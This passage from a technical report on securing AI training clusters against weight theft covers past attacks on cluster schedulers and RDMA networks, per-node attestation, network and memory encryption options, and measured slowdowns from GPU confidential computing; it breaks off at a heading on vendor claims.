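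In February 2026 MUNGE's developers announced a flaw that attackers could exploit without root. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker with local access could extract key material from the service's memory and impersonate any user, including root. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026), who leads Slurm development at NVIDIA, told administrators to treat it like a flaw that gives any local user root.

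Administrators made the repair by installing a new version and restarting the service, and several reported doing this on running clusters without trouble. Replacing the key was harder. Wickberg knew of no safe way to do it while the cluster was running, and advised against it for sites that patched promptly. An operator who suspected that someone had already copied the key would have to stop the cluster to replace it, or keep using a key that the attacker might have.

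Attackers have already used scheduling software to spread through AI clusters. Ray, an open-source framework, distributes AI work over many machines, and the affected installations accepted jobs without a login. Its maintainers in effect designed it for a trusted enclave, since they intended it for strictly controlled networks and tell users to enforce security outside the cluster. Many operators exposed it to the internet. In March 2024 Oligo, which sells protection for such systems, reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data, in a campaign it called ShadowRay.

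In early November 2025, Oligo identified a second wave of attacks that may have begun in September 2024. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their program on every active node of a cluster, without exploiting another flaw to move between machines. They held processor use to about 60 per cent and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. One of their remote sessions lasted 22 hours. They distributed their software through GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they were operating from GitHub.

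Lumelsky and Elbaz also report more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. Some are decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised.

The ShadowRay attacks can support either design. The attackers came in through an interface that Ray's maintainers had told operators to protect, so a proper boundary would have kept them out. Once inside, however, they could reach every node in the cluster through Ray.

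### Memory that other machines can read

RDMA has few built-in checks. When a program opens a region of memory to other machines, those machines need a number called a remote key to read or write it. The network card also checks that packets arrive with the expected sequence numbers.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found that the security mechanisms in InfiniBand-based systems were insufficient against attackers on the network and on the connected machines. Its attacks included unauthorised memory access and denial of service. Taranov (2021) summarised the work in a talk as ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations. The paper describes the mitigations as deployable on existing networks, so operators could fix at least part of the problem without replacing their hardware.

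*NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an attacker without administrator rights could insert forged packets into other users' RDMA connections, even with IPsec, a standard way to protect network traffic, switched on. In the experiments, the attacker could write to a storage drive on another machine, or make that drive's user see false data without changing what was stored on it.

Manufacturers may have since fixed some of these weaknesses, but the underlying design has not changed much. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an RDMA system for programmable network cards, still describes the built-in checks as insufficient.

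In the example cluster, what an intruder can reach depends largely on which memory the training program opens to remote access. If it opens only the areas that hold gradients and intermediate results, the intruder has to defeat the checks to reach other nodes' weights. If it opens all GPU memory for convenience, an intruder who obtains the remote keys can read the weights without breaking into the other nodes. At 400 GB a second, one node could collect the full 2 TB in about five seconds. That is about as much as it sends during 17 training steps, so an operator who watches only traffic volume might not notice.

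### The management plane as a multiplier

An intruder who takes a management server may gain control of all 1,024 nodes. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that such a compromise can spread across a cluster, and recommends treating the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, a label for systems that can control everything else. An operator would do this by isolating the network, protecting access to the baseboard management controllers, monitoring the network where possible and vetting firmware suppliers.

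These controllers are attractive targets because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, they can change startup settings, install firmware and decide how a server boots. Their list of known weaknesses includes leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that give full remote access. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk, so an operator who wipes a suspect node and returns it to the job may let the intruder back in.

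An intruder on an ordinary node does not automatically reach the management layer. Guo and colleagues describe separate management networks that only authorised administrators can use, behind an extra login. The separation cannot be complete, because nodes depend on management servers for configuration and job assignments, and those servers have to accept requests from every node, including a compromised one.

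The usual security standards give operators limited help. The Foundation for American Innovation's survey covered several from NIST, ISO/IEC 27001 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It found that they were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain essential. According to the survey, they do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, and they lack common terms for events such as tampering with a checkpoint. The survey also warned that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not keep up with the traffic in a training cluster. Limits on what each machine can reach become more important where an operator cannot watch the fabric closely.

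### The blast radius in the example cluster

The table shows how many of the weights an intruder can reach from one compromised node under different internal controls. It assumes the management plane is intact and the intruder cannot use the scheduler to get more access.

| Control inside the boundary | Weights within reach of one node |
|---|---|
| None, with checkpoints mounted on every node | 2 TB |
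| Encryption of the whole file system | 2 TB, because the node receives readable files |
| A network partition for each job | 2 TB, because checkpoints remain mounted |
| Traffic with the 62 necessary peers only | 2 TB, because checkpoints remain mounted |
| Storage that gives each node only its own piece | 62.5 GB, plus whatever it can take from any other node |
| The same storage limit, with traffic to 62 peers only | 62.5 GB, plus whatever it can take from those peers |
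| The same two limits, with peers that expose no weights to it | 62.5 GB |

The network limits do not protect the model while every node can read every checkpoint. Once the operator fixes the storage, limiting each node to 62 peers cuts the number of machines an intruder can contact directly by 94 per cent, from 1,023 to 62. But those 62 include the 31 peers that hold the rest of the node's copy of the model, so an intruder who can break into them can still assemble the full 2 TB.

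The storage limit is therefore the most valuable control, followed by controls that stop one node from reading or taking over its neighbours. An egress cap applies in every row of the table, because an intruder who has gathered the weights still has to get them out. With these limits and the cap in place, a thief has to compromise many machines and then stay undetected through a slow transfer.

### If one job fills the cluster

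Defenders of the enclave can argue, largely correctly, that containment does little when every node belongs to the same run. A partition around the job encloses the whole cluster, and a method that worked on one node will probably work on the next 31 identical ones. ShadowRay's attackers automated this kind of spread.

The reply is weaker for storage. The store may still hold checkpoints from earlier jobs, in which case an intruder on a node with access to the whole store can read every model on it. Limiting the node to the current run's files protects the older models, and limiting it to its own piece of the current model protects most of that model too. Neither limit puts a check in the path of the fast traffic.

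An intruder who needs 32 nodes is also more likely to be caught than one who needs only one. If each additional break-in carried an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, an intruder taking 31 more nodes would be caught about 80 per cent of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because a program that spreads in seconds may finish before anyone responds. Requiring more break-ins helps only if the operator can detect them and isolate a node quickly.

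Containment also affects how much the operator has to shut down afterwards. If the operator can establish that the intruder never got beyond one node, it can replace that node with a spare and continue the run from a trusted checkpoint. If all the nodes share a key and can write to the same files, the operator has reason to doubt every node and every recent checkpoint. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an older GPU, NVIDIA's A100, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, stopping the example cluster's 8,192 GPUs would cost roughly $590,000 to $790,000 a day.

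## How would every node be verified?

To limit what each node can reach, the operator must reliably tell nodes apart and know what each is running. Under per-node zero trust, a node proves which software it has loaded and receives in return a short-lived identity, access to the job's network and the keys to its own files. Its network cards can then confirm that each packet comes from a permitted sender without inspecting the packet's contents. These checks keep out unapproved machines, forged messages and intruders from other jobs. They do much less against an intruder who gets in through the approved training program, because the compromised node still passes every check.

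### One node joins a job

Suppose a node in the example cluster fails and a spare replaces it. The spare needs one thirty-second of the model and contact with 62 peers. The steps below combine a key-release procedure from NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* with the network steps that a training job also needs.

1. The node starts up. Each stage of the startup software computes a hash of the next stage and stores it in protected hardware before running it. Engineers call this measured boot. It proves nothing to anyone yet, but it leaves a record that software loaded later cannot rewrite.
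2. The node sends evidence to a verifier, a separate server that the operator trusts. The node's hardware signs the stored hashes together with a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The signature proves to the verifier that the record comes from genuine hardware and is not a copy of an old one. The GPUs can add reports of their own. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), such a report shows that NVIDIA made the GPU and that it is running in its confidential mode, which protects its memory from the host.
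3. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved values. A match tells the operator that the node loaded approved software.
4. The verifier issues a token that expires after a short time, such as an hour. The token is the node's identity, and it proves to other systems in the cluster that the verifier accepted the node recently. The operator should tie it to a private key that cannot leave the node's hardware, because otherwise an intruder could copy the token to another machine.
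5. The node presents its token to the system that manages the fabric. That system checks the scheduler's assignment and adds the node to the job's network partition. The node has now proved to the network that it is both approved and assigned.
6. A key server checks the token and sends the keys for the node's part of the checkpoint and the training data.
7. The node contacts its first peer. Each proves to the other that it holds a valid identity, and the two agree on keys for their connection. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPUs to do this themselves, with identity keys built in at the factory, so that neither side has to rely on the other's operating system.

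Withholding the file keys makes the rest of the sequence enforceable. A scheduler can refuse to use an unverified node, but an attacker who controls the scheduler can bypass that rule. If the files stay encrypted until the key server has received a valid token, the attacker's unverified node cannot read the model from storage.

The operator also has new systems to defend. Anyone who can edit the list of approved values can get any software accepted, and anyone who controls the key server has the keys. Both need at least as much protection as the rest of the management plane. In NVIDIA's design, the verifier can also send evidence to services run by NVIDIA or Intel. A cluster with no outside connections could not reach them, so its operator would have to run the whole verifier inside the cluster and bring in new approved values by hand.

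### How often to check

NIST doesn't specify how long a session lasts, so an operator can check a node when it joins the cluster, when it joins a job, when it opens a connection, or each time it sends a packet.

The cluster can check each node when it starts up and joins. The example cluster needs 1,024 of these checks, plus another whenever a machine restarts or returns from repair. The check catches a foreign machine plugged into the fabric. It can also catch a returning node whose firmware an intruder has altered, if the measurements cover that firmware. It cannot detect an intruder who gets in after startup.

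A per-job check verifies each node's assignment and which files it may use for that job. At Lablup's rate of about three sessions a day, this would take about 3,000 node checks a day if every job used the whole cluster. These checks stop an intruder in one team's job from reaching another team's nodes or reading the checkpoints of earlier models. When a single run fills the cluster, no other team has nodes to protect, but the checks still protect the older checkpoints.

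Two nodes identify each other before they exchange data, once for each of the nearly 32,000 permitted pairs. An intruder on one node then cannot contact the 961 nodes outside that node's peer group or pose as a different node. Slurm's shared MUNGE key does not provide this protection. If every node has its own key, an intruder who steals one can pose only as that node.

Checking every packet requires far more checks. If each packet carries 4,096 bytes, a node sends about 30 million packets each time the cluster averages its gradients. Each check is routine, though. The sending network card uses a key to compute a short tag from the packet's contents, and the receiving card recomputes the tag and drops the packet if the tags don't match.

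These tags defend against forged packets like the ones *NeVerMore* injected into other users' RDMA connections. On InfiniBand-type networks, a packet identifies the connection it is going to but not the one it came from, so membership of a partition does not prove which program sent it. The tag has to use a key that belongs to the right job or connection, because *NeVerMore*'s attacker shared a machine with the victim, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains that IPsec protects traffic between endpoints without identifying which workload it belongs to.

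A network card that checks a packet's tag establishes only that the sender held the right key. An inspection device has to interpret the packet's contents and judge whether they are harmful, which the Foundation for American Innovation considers impractical on a GPU fabric. An operator can also leave out the packet checks and still verify every node with the other three checks, which take place before the fast traffic starts.

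### What enforces the checks

Partition keys and DPU rules control which nodes can communicate. MACsec, PSP, Ultra Ethernet's security layer and encrypted GPU links protect traffic in transit, and TEEs protect data in memory. The last column of the table covers the case where an intruder has root on the host's operating system.

| Mechanism | Where it works | Who holds the keys or sets the rules | What the intruder can still do |
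|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partition keys | Scale-out fabric | The fabric's central controller | Reach every node in the same partition |
| Rules on a DPU | The node's network card | Cluster administrators, through the card's own processor | Use the permitted routes, but not change them |
| MACsec | One link between two ports | The devices at each end of the link | Read and forge the host's own traffic |
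| PSP | Traffic between two endpoints | The card keeps a master key, and the host handles connection keys | Read and forge the host's own connections |
| Ultra Ethernet security | Transport protocol, for a group of nodes | A key manager, which gives every member the same key | Forge any member's traffic, if the key passes through the host unprotected |
| Encrypted GPU links | Scale-up fabric | The GPUs | Interrupt the traffic, but not read it |
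| TEEs | Processor and GPU memory | The processor and GPU hardware | Stop the job, but not read its memory |

### Limiting which nodes can communicate

An InfiniBand partition key is a label, not a secret. Two ports can exchange traffic only if they belong to the same partition, and a central controller called the subnet manager assigns ports to partitions. According to NVIDIA, the fabric enforces this rule, so a misconfigured host cannot get around it. Nodes in the same partition can reach each other freely.

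By default, NVIDIA's fabric management software makes every node a full member of one partition, so every node can reach every other. NVIDIA advises operators to change the default to limited membership, which lets nodes reach full members but not each other, and to create a separate partition for each tenant.

NVIDIA presents central control as a strength, because endpoints that set their own policies can set inconsistent ones. Central control also lets an intruder who takes over the subnet manager rewrite every partition. Oracle, which gives customers root access to the GPU clusters it rents out, says that InfiniBand's designers did not have hostile tenants in mind and that securing it against them is notoriously difficult. For rented machines, NVIDIA now offers a ready-made profile that also protects the fabric's management messages with keys and uses each device's hardware identifier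 to control access.

Partitions could also divide a single run. In the example cluster, 32 groups of nodes each hold one copy of the model. The nodes are also grouped a second way, into 32 groups whose members all hold the same piece of the model. If each of these 64 groups had its own partition, every node would belong to two partitions and could reach exactly its 62 peers. The training software would have to send each exchange through the right partition, and the fabric manager would have to update two memberships whenever the scheduler replaced a node.

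A DPU applies such rules at the node itself, dropping any packet addressed to a peer that the node has no permission to contact. NVIDIA's BlueField cards have a zero trust mode that locks the host's administrator out of the card, so that an intruder with root on the host cannot delete the rules. In this mode, according to NVIDIA, the data centre's administrators control the card through its own processor or the baseboard management controller. An intruder who has taken over that controller may therefore be able to reach the card too.

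DPUs can also protect storage, where limiting access reduces the blast radius most. Newburn (2023), in *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center*, proposed giving storage credentials to the DPU instead of the compute node. The DPU connects to the file system and uses the scheduler's record of which user has which node to decide what to pass on. An operator could use the same arrangement to give each node only its own piece of the checkpoint. An intruder with root on the host would find no storage credentials to steal, but could still read whatever the DPU delivered.

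These rules cover only traffic that passes through the DPU. In a cluster with separate networks, like Lablup's, GPU traffic would bypass a DPU on the storage network, so the operator would also need partitions or encryption on the GPU network.

### Encrypting the traffic

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic on a single link. *P4-MACsec* (2019) describes a component on each host that negotiates keys with the other end of the link, and a check value in each packet that reveals tampering. Someone who taps the cable therefore can't read the traffic or alter it undetected. But when MACsec runs hop by hop, each switch decrypts packets before forwarding them, so an intruder on a switch can read everything that passes through it. MACsec can support terabits of throughput, but according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, it lacks the features and scalability that scale-out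 networks need.

PSP, a protocol from Google, encrypts data from one endpoint to the other. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, each network card generates a device key that must never leave its hardware. For every incoming packet, the card computes the connection's key from the device key and a value in the packet's header. PSP can therefore handle large numbers of connections without the card storing a key for each one. The host supplies the keys for outgoing traffic. The card usually replaces its device key daily.

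An intruder with root can therefore obtain the keys to the host's own connections, but not the keys that protect traffic between other machines. According to the kernel documentation, the driver for some cards should discard the old device keys at startup, in case an earlier operating system obtained keys derived from them. This helps when a node passes from one job to another.

PSP has two gaps for training clusters. The Linux kernel supports it only for TCP, the ordinary internet connection protocol, and not for RDMA. PSP also relies on other protocols to exchange keys, so it does not by itself establish who the peer is. Nodes would have to establish that using the identities from the joining sequence.

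The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group formed in 2023, addresses both RDMA and job membership with an optional security layer in its network standard. The standard treats switches as untrusted, but they still have to mark packets to signal congestion, so the protocol leaves those marks unauthenticated and limits what they can trigger. Endpoints that may communicate form a secure domain, which can serve one job or several. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), a key manager gives every member of the domain the same key. Each member can use that key directly or derive its own sending key from the domain key and its network address.

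Separate sending keys matter because one key can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets. The paper puts the limit between 2^27 (134 million) and 2^34.5 (24 billion), depending on the security assumptions. In the example cluster, the nodes together send about 30 billion packets each time they average gradients, so if they all used the domain key directly, they would pass even the higher limit within one step. If each of a node's eight network ports derived its own key, a key would last about 36 steps at the lower limit and 6,600 at the higher one. The protocol can also change the derived keys automatically as the packet count rises.

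Derived keys do not protect the members from each other. Anyone who has the domain key can compute another member's sending key from its address, then forge that member's traffic or read any of it they capture. An intruder with root may be able to get the domain key, depending on how the key reaches the network card. In the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026), the key manager sends the key through a privileged program on the host and then through the card's driver, either raw or wrapped (encrypted with another key). The intruder could read a raw key on the way. If only the card can unwrap the key, the intruder cannot read it but can still send traffic through the card, which will tag that traffic as genuine.

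Smaller domains reduce the damage from stolen keys. If the operator used the 64 groups described above as secure domains, a node would hold two domain keys, and an intruder who stole them could impersonate only that node's 62 peers. After a break-in, the key manager would have to issue new keys to the remaining members of both groups.

### Protecting memory from the host

Network encryption ends at the card, and the data then sits in memory that root can normally read. A TEE is meant to prevent root from reading it. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes this as moving the security boundary from the perimeter to the hardware.

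*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes such a system. The job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and the host's operating system never has the keys. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between processor and GPU and among the GPUs. The GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds. If the TEEs work, an intruder with root on the host could read the node's share of the weights only in encrypted form, but could still shut the job down.

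Newer hardware extends this protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, VentureBeat reports. One copy of the example model occupies 256 GPUs, so it would need at least four racks. The traffic between them would still need separate protection. Verifying a rack is also harder than verifying a server. A talk at CC Summit (2026) described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system, and presented NVIDIA's approach to doing this over several nodes.

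NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, which run each program in its own protected virtual machine, does not cover network or storage security. NVIDIA says applications must set up their own secure channels and use suitable confidential storage. In a training cluster, something like the Ultra Ethernet security layer would need to protect the gradients that leave the node.

The path between the GPU and the network card also needs protection. Ultra Ethernet's security layer does not cover how the card reads and writes the host's memory. Its designers intend it to work alongside TDISP, a standard for attaching devices securely to a TEE. Without that secure attachment, a compromised host might read the data before the card encrypts it. Newburn's 2023 slides showed protection spanning the processor, GPU and DPU only as a future possibility.

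Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's TEE, so a flaw there could expose the GPU too. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory isolation and the processor does not have to be trusted. TEEs are designed to stop software attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that they are not secure by design against someone with physical access.

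### What a passed check leaves open

Attestation reports what a node loaded at launch, so a second attestation would give the same result even if an intruder had since exploited a flaw in a running program. A node that ran the ShadowRay attackers' programs through an approved copy of Ray would have kept passing attestation, unless the operator had also checked the code Ray was distributing.

Besides requiring signed code, Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding environments, in which researchers write and run code directly, from the enclaves that hold weights. This would remove an easy way to introduce unchecked code, though it would be less convenient for researchers. Signed programs can still contain flaws.

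TEEs have the same weakness. They protect a program from the machine it runs on, but not from an attacker who breaks into the program. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design does not cover. The protection is most valuable when someone else runs the machines. If a developer owns its cluster, TEEs still protect it from its own administrators and from an intruder with root on the host. They do little against a malicious library inside the training program, because the library runs in the protected area with access to the weights.

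Encryption between two nodes does not help if one of them is hostile, because that node holds its keys legitimately and can attach a valid authentication tag to false gradients. To catch it, the operator has to check each node's results, for example by repeating a sample of its calculations on another machine and comparing the answers.

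## How much does verification slow training?

Most checks on a node take place before training starts, so they slow it very little. Encryption during training can slow it much more, depending on where it happens. If the network cards encrypt the traffic between nodes, the slowdown should be well under 1 per cent, though no one seems to have published a test on a GPU training cluster. Running the GPUs in TEEs made training steps 11 to 48 per cent longer in independent tests on single servers. The slowdown would probably be greater on a large cluster, because on current systems TEEs stop GPUs from exchanging data directly with the network cards.

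### Costs at the start of a job

A node has to wait for the verifier's approval before it receives the keys to its files. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event" but does not give a duration. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also leaves attestation out of its measurements.

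At Lablup's rate of about three job starts a day, a one-minute delay for attestation at each start would take up three minutes a day, or 0.2 per cent of the cluster's time. A ten-minute delay would take up 2 per cent.

The delay depends partly on how many nodes the operator can check at once. One verifier checking 1,024 nodes in turn, at one second each, would take 17 minutes, while ten working in parallel would take less than two. The operator can also check spare nodes regularly, so that a replacement is ready when a node fails.

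TEEs also slow startup. A GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so the processor encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. On a server with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, this cut the speed of loading data onto a GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 GB a second. In the example cluster, each GPU would need about 13 seconds instead of one to load its 47 GB share of a checkpoint. Lablup's nodes took about 25 minutes to load their data at the start of a run, so about 12 extra seconds hardly matter. Each checkpoint save, every two hours or so, would add a similar delay.

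### A simple model of the cost per step

Suppose that GPUs spend a share *f* of each training step waiting for data from other GPUs, and that encryption leaves a fraction *r* of the bandwidth. The waiting takes 1/*r* times as long and the rest of the step is unchanged, so the step time grows by a factor of

1 + *f*(1/*r* − 1).

When *f* = 0.2 and encryption adds 32 bytes to each 4,096-byte frame, *r* is about 0.992 and the step takes 0.16 per cent longer, which adds less than four hours to a 90-day run. With the same *f*, if encryption halves the bandwidth, the step takes 20 per cent longer and the run takes another 18 days. The extra bytes therefore matter little, and the slowdown depends mainly on whether the encryption hardware can keep up with the link.

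The model underestimates the slowdown in several ways. It treats *f* as fixed, but training programs often send gradients while the GPUs are still computing. If communication takes 60 per cent of a step and overlaps completely with the computing, the GPUs never wait for it, and the model predicts no slowdown. But halving the bandwidth would stretch the communication to 120 per cent of the original step, making the step at least 20 per cent longer.

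It also leaves out delays that do not depend on the amount of data. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that TEEs added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange between GPUs in a server. In the example cluster, averaging the gradients takes 62 rounds of messages among 32 nodes. If each round between nodes took 15 microseconds longer, averaging would take about a millisecond longer, while sending the data takes at least 300 milliseconds. But if the training program split the gradients into 140 batches and sent them one after another, the delays would add up to about 130 milliseconds.

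Finally, every node has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose each node has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling briefly during a step, perhaps while it changes its encryption keys. With 1,024 nodes, at least one would stall in 64 per cent of steps, though a test on one server would barely show the problem.

### Why an early study found a 42-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trained six older image and language models with and without TEE protection. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average with protection as without it. For GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, they took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight.

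These slowdowns come largely from the setup. NVIDIA had not publicly released drivers for TEEs spanning several GPUs, so the team wrote its own encryption programs to run on the GPUs. Encryption suits a GPU because it can process many blocks at once. The authentication code is harder to parallelize because each step normally depends on the one before. The team split this work into parallel chains, but dedicated circuits could still be much faster.

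Lee and colleagues checked their programs against a real TEE on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The running times for the language models differed by only 1.3 per cent on average. But the check used one GPU, so it didn't test whether the programs accurately imitated encryption between GPUs. NVIDIA's design for Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it.

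The training program also sent its gradients in many batches, 142 per step for GPT-2 XL. With four GPUs, each GPU performed 12 authenticated encryptions or decryptions per batch, or 1,704 per step. Each GPU processed only one training example at a time, so there was little computation to overlap with the communication.

Without TEEs, the exchanges took at most 2.6 per cent of the GPT-2 XL step. In the simple model, lost bandwidth alone could explain a 41.6-fold slowdown only if encryption left less than a thousandth of the bandwidth. The many separate operations are a more plausible explanation, and the team's remedy supports it. Raising the size limit for a batch from the default to 400 MB cut the number of transfers from 145 to nine. The protected run on four GPUs then went 7.3 times faster, though it still took 3.03 times as long as the unprotected one.

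The slowdown also depends on how the program divides the work. When the team used a method that spreads the weights and gradients over the GPUs, TEE protection slowed training on two GPUs by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the tuned version of the original method. The study therefore overstates how much encryption slows training on newer hardware, but it was right that many small exchanges slow training, which later tests also found.

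### What Blackwell achieves within a server

Two tests published in June 2026 used real Blackwell TEEs. Each compared the same machine with protection on and off, and the protection covered the processor's memory as well as the GPUs'.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, staff of Confidential.ai trained two models on eight B200s. With confidential computing on, a training step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13 per cent longer. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, slowed by 11 per cent. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 41-billion-parameter model slowed by 24 per cent, because lower precision shortens computation but not communication, so the GPUs spend a larger share of each step on encrypted traffic.

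Verma and Drean tested eight B300s, a newer Blackwell model, and eight H200s from the Hopper generation. They work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs for its customers and so would have preferred small figures, but they reported larger ones. Their results are for throughput, and the table converts them all to step times. A 21 per cent loss of throughput, for example, means that each step takes 27 per cent longer.

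| Test | GPUs | Training | Step time with TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, with emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 41.6 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, with emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, larger batches of gradients | 3.03 times as long |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% longer |
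| Same | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 24% longer |
| Same | 8 B200s | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 11% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% longer |

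LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each step needs less computing but much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. A frontier run trains all the weights and does a lot of computing per step, so the other rows are a better guide to it.

The remaining gap between 13 and 27 per cent is hard to interpret because the tests used different models, training software and GPUs, and Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once with protection and once without. An operator planning a run on similar servers could reasonably expect a slowdown in that range, but should test its own training program before relying on either figure.

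### Where the time goes

GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed inside a TEE. The delays come from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU.

In the B200 tests, encrypted connections between GPUs kept 82 to 89 per cent of their unencrypted bandwidth. The time for a small write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The same paper reports a 10 per cent loss of speed in all-reduce, but its measurements of 185 GB a second without protection and 156 GB a second with it amount to a 16 per cent loss.

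Even 16 per cent does not easily explain why steps took 13 per cent longer. In the simple model, the GPUs would have to spend 71 per cent of each step waiting on communication. If they spent 20 per cent (*f* = 0.2), steps would be less than 4 per cent longer. The all-reduce test used four GPUs and the training test used eight, so the comparison is rough, but delays that don't depend on the amount of data probably cause much of the slowdown.

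The Hopper results also support this. Verma and Drean found that the H200s, which do not encrypt the traffic between GPUs, had nearly the same delay per exchange as the B300s, which do. They conclude that the delay comes from the GPU's firmware setting up each operation, but they could not confirm this because the firmware is closed.

Without TEEs, the switches that connect the GPUs can add up gradients, which reduces traffic and frees the GPUs for other work. Blackwell's TEE design also prevents this, because the switches are outside the protected area and can't read the data, so the GPUs have to do the adding. This is more secure, but it will be difficult to speed up without trusting the switches.

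Commands from the processor to the GPU also take longer. On the B300s, the time to start one piece of GPU code rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. A training step that started 1,000 pieces in sequence would take about 19 milliseconds longer. That is negligible in the 14-second step of the B200 test but would be almost 2 per cent of a one-second step. Programs can avoid some of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command.

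### Encrypting traffic between nodes

Neither Blackwell test measured traffic between servers, where per-node zero trust needs encryption most. An operator can have the network cards encrypt that traffic with or without putting the GPUs in TEEs.

Without TEEs, encryption has to happen on the network card. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that at hundreds of gigabits a second, ordinary networking software can already become a bottleneck for training. Encrypting the data on the processor would be far slower. In the tests for *RoCE BALBOA*, encryption on a server processor reached about 3.6 GB a second. At that speed, a node in the example cluster would need 34 seconds to encrypt the 121 GB it sends in each round of gradient averaging, which otherwise takes about 0.3 seconds.

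*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) showed in the laboratory that programmable network cards can authenticate and encrypt RDMA traffic at the full speed of the link, adding less than 9 per cent to the latency. If a message normally takes five microseconds, that is less than half a microsecond per message. The 62 rounds of gradient averaging would take about 28 microseconds longer, which is less than TEEs added in three exchanges.

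The older results also involve slower links. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) reports that a BlueField card encrypted IPsec traffic ten times as fast as software did, but that is little evidence of whether such a card can keep a 400-gigabit port full. According to *RoCE BALBOA*, recent work on secure RDMA protocols had reached only 25 gigabits a second, a sixteenth the speed of one of Lablup's ports. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) says existing methods either lose some of RDMA's speed or need more expensive custom hardware.

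There seems to be no published test of encrypted RDMA on a GPU training cluster. The simple model's 0.16 per cent is therefore only an estimate, though a reasonable one for cards that encrypt at the full speed of the link.

TEEs create a different problem. Network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell servers in the B200 tests. Data must instead go from the GPU to its node's CPU, then to the other node's CPU, and then to the receiving GPU, with encryption through the bounce buffers at both ends. Lee and colleagues had already expected CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extended beyond a single server.

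No one measured the effect, but it can be estimated. One of the B200 tests moved data through the bounce buffers at about 10 GB a second per GPU, and each GPU in Lablup's cluster has a 50 GB-a-second network port. That gives *r* = 0.2, and with *f* = 0.2 the step would take 1.8 times as long. At the 3.5 GB a second measured in another part of the same study, it would take about 3.7 times as long. Either slowdown would be unacceptable for most frontier runs.

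The remedy is to use the TDISP standard, which lets the network card and the GPU join the same protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that encrypting data directly on the connection is faster than using bounce buffers, and that Blackwell can do it with a compatible processor. But the B200 system did not yet have the hardware and driver support when Confidential.ai tested it. Until it does, an operator who wants TEEs on thousands of GPUs has to either accept a large slowdown or limit the TEEs to individual servers and leave the traffic between servers outside them.

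Leaving that traffic outside would not help much in this case, because the network card still could not read the GPU's protected memory. The practical alternative is to run the GPUs without TEEs and encrypt traffic on the network card, but an intruder with root access to a node could then read its data.

### What the vendors claim

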